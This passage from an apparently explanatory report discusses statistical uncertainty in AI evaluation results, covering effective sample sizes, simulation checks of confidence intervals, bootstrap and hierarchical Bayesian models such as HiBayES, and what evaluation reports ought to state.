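The hidden variances sum to 1, so the true average is the probability that a standard normal variable is below −0.59, or 27.8%. On the scale of success rates, the recipe gives variance components of about 0.06, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.06, with correlations of about 0.5 within families and developers.

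The variance of the saved averages is the true variance of the procedure, and dividing 0.152 by it should give about 34. Close to 95% of the saved intervals should contain 27.8%. A programmer can check the simulation against the table, which gives approximate values calculated from the formulas.

| How the analyst computes the interval | Half-width (points) | Intervals containing the true average |
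|---|---|---|
| All 4,000 cells independent | 1.2 | 14% |
| Tasks and models crossed, no groups | 8.6 | 78% |
| Families and developers as groups, multiplier 1.96 | 13.2 | 90% |
| Families and developers as groups, multiplier 2.78 | 18.7 | 97% |

The last method is slightly too cautious because it treats the whole variance as if it came from five groups, although 50 families are enough to estimate the task part fairly well. The same test works for a bootstrap. If Owen's row-and-column method redraws whole families and whole developers, it understates the developer contribution to the variance by a fifth on average, because there are only five developers.

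The number of trials limits how small an error a simulation can detect. Chandrahas checked the bootstrap intervals in *evalci* with 200 synthetic trials. For a correct 95% interval, the measured share of trials in which the interval contains the true value would have a standard error of 1.5 points. The check would therefore catch a serious error but could easily miss a true share of 93%. With 2,000 trials, the standard error would be 0.5 points.

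Hung's study shows why an estimate may need a simulated baseline. Hung asked eight language models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down, using five kinds of prompt. Five models gave complete enough answers for the main analysis. The kind of prompt accounted for an estimated 87.6% of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's. Hung then generated 200 synthetic studies of the same size in which the kind of prompt had no effect. The true share in these studies was zero, but the estimate averaged 27.8% and reached 44.2% in one study. The real result is far above that range, so the effect of the prompt is clear. Without the simulation, an estimate of 30% might have been mistaken for a substantial effect, although it is close to the average estimate when there is no effect.

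A simulation tests the method only under the assumptions in the program. If all 20 models share some effect that would differ in another set of models, the programmer has to add it as one extra draw per panel. With that draw included, the intervals will contain the true average less often.

### Would a Bayesian model make the number unnecessary?

A reader usually wants to know the average and how uncertain it is, so an analyst could fit one statistical model to all the attempts and report its interval without calculating an effective number. The UK AI Security Institute's software package *HiBayES* does this for AI evaluations. It fits *hierarchical Bayesian models*, which give each group its own effect and estimate how widely the effects vary. These models move each group's estimate part of the way towards the overall average, and further when the group has little data. The analyst also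 supplies a *prior*, which states how plausible each value is before the data come in.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the approach on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose estimated success rates were 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. A plain average over all questions would be about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical estimate is midway between the two rates, and its interval includes both. In another example, four models made repeated attempts at 165 agent tasks, usually succeeding every time or failing every time on a given task. A Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each task fitted these results better than one without.

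This approach handles missing cells and unequal groups, keeps success rates between 0 and 1, and allows asymmetric intervals. An effective number only summarises a variance, so a full model is better for rare failures, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* acknowledged.

But the analyst still has to decide which groups to include. A Bayesian model that treats the 20 models as independent will give an interval that is too narrow, just as the simpler formulas do. Luettgau and colleagues mention model families as a possible source of variation, but none of their three worked examples includes them.

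The prior also matters a lot when there are few groups. In the example with two subjects, the prior for the spread between subjects puts 95% of its probability below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, but the two estimated success rates are about 1.8 apart. Two subjects provide very little information about how much subjects vary, so a different prior could give a very different interval for the overall rate. In response to the general worry about priors, Luettgau and colleagues say that analysts state them openly, so others can criticise them. They also recommend checking what a prior implies before fitting the model. Both are good practice, but neither adds data. Hardy and colleagues similarly say in their study of agent leaderboards that hierarchical priors can produce estimates for comparisons that the data barely support, but can't replace the missing evidence.

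The main argument for keeping the effective number is that calculating it shows which resource is scarce. A wide interval shows that an evaluator needs more data, but not what kind. The options compare as follows in the invented panel.

| Change to the panel | Effective cells |
|---|---|
| None | 34 |
| Ten attempts per cell instead of five | 34 |
| 100 task families instead of 50 | 37 |
| Eight models from each developer instead of four | 37 |
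| Ten developers instead of five | 58 |

Each of the four changes doubles the number of attempts to 40,000, but only adding developers raises the effective sample size much. Even an unlimited number of tasks would raise it only to about 41.

The two approaches also work well together. Hardy and colleagues based their projections for other designs on variance components from a Bayesian model. An analyst can likewise compute the effective size from each set of plausible values that the software generates, which gives an interval for the effective size. The "n_eff" that *HiBayES* prints is the effective size of the simulated chain described earlier, not of the data.

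If a report has room for only the effective number or the interval, it should give the interval, because the effective number alone leaves readers to work out the precision. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which describes another statistics package, mostly uses non-Bayesian methods, although it acknowledges that one of its recommended intervals is evidence in favour of Bayesian ones. It considers the lack of any uncertainty estimate in much AI evaluation a far greater risk than the choice between methods. It also suggests, without testing the idea, that people may ignore even well-calibrated uncertainty when they make decisions.

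### What to report beside the number

An effective number should appear in the same sentence as its target quantity and unit, because it is easy to misread on its own. For the invented panel, a report could state: "The average success rate of models in general on tasks of this kind is 28% (95% interval 9% to 47%). For estimating this average, the 4,000 cells are equivalent to about 34 independent cells, or 26 to 48 if the correlation within developers is between 0.8 and 0.2."

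Readers also need the numbers of families and developers, since these limit the precision more than the number of cells does. The report should list the variance components with their intervals, state which parts of the panel it treats as fixed, and separate estimated correlations from assumed ones. It should also name the errors the calculation leaves out, such as those from a lenient grader, a biased choice of tasks or a weakness that every model shares. The checklist in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* adds exact model versions and access dates, temperature, the number of runs, the rate of unusable outputs, and public data and code.

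Publishing a very wide range can prevent a bad decision, because the point estimate alone doesn't show how uncertain the result is. For example, Gringras concluded from the reliability interval mentioned earlier that nobody should use a combined safety score by itself to decide whether to deploy a model.
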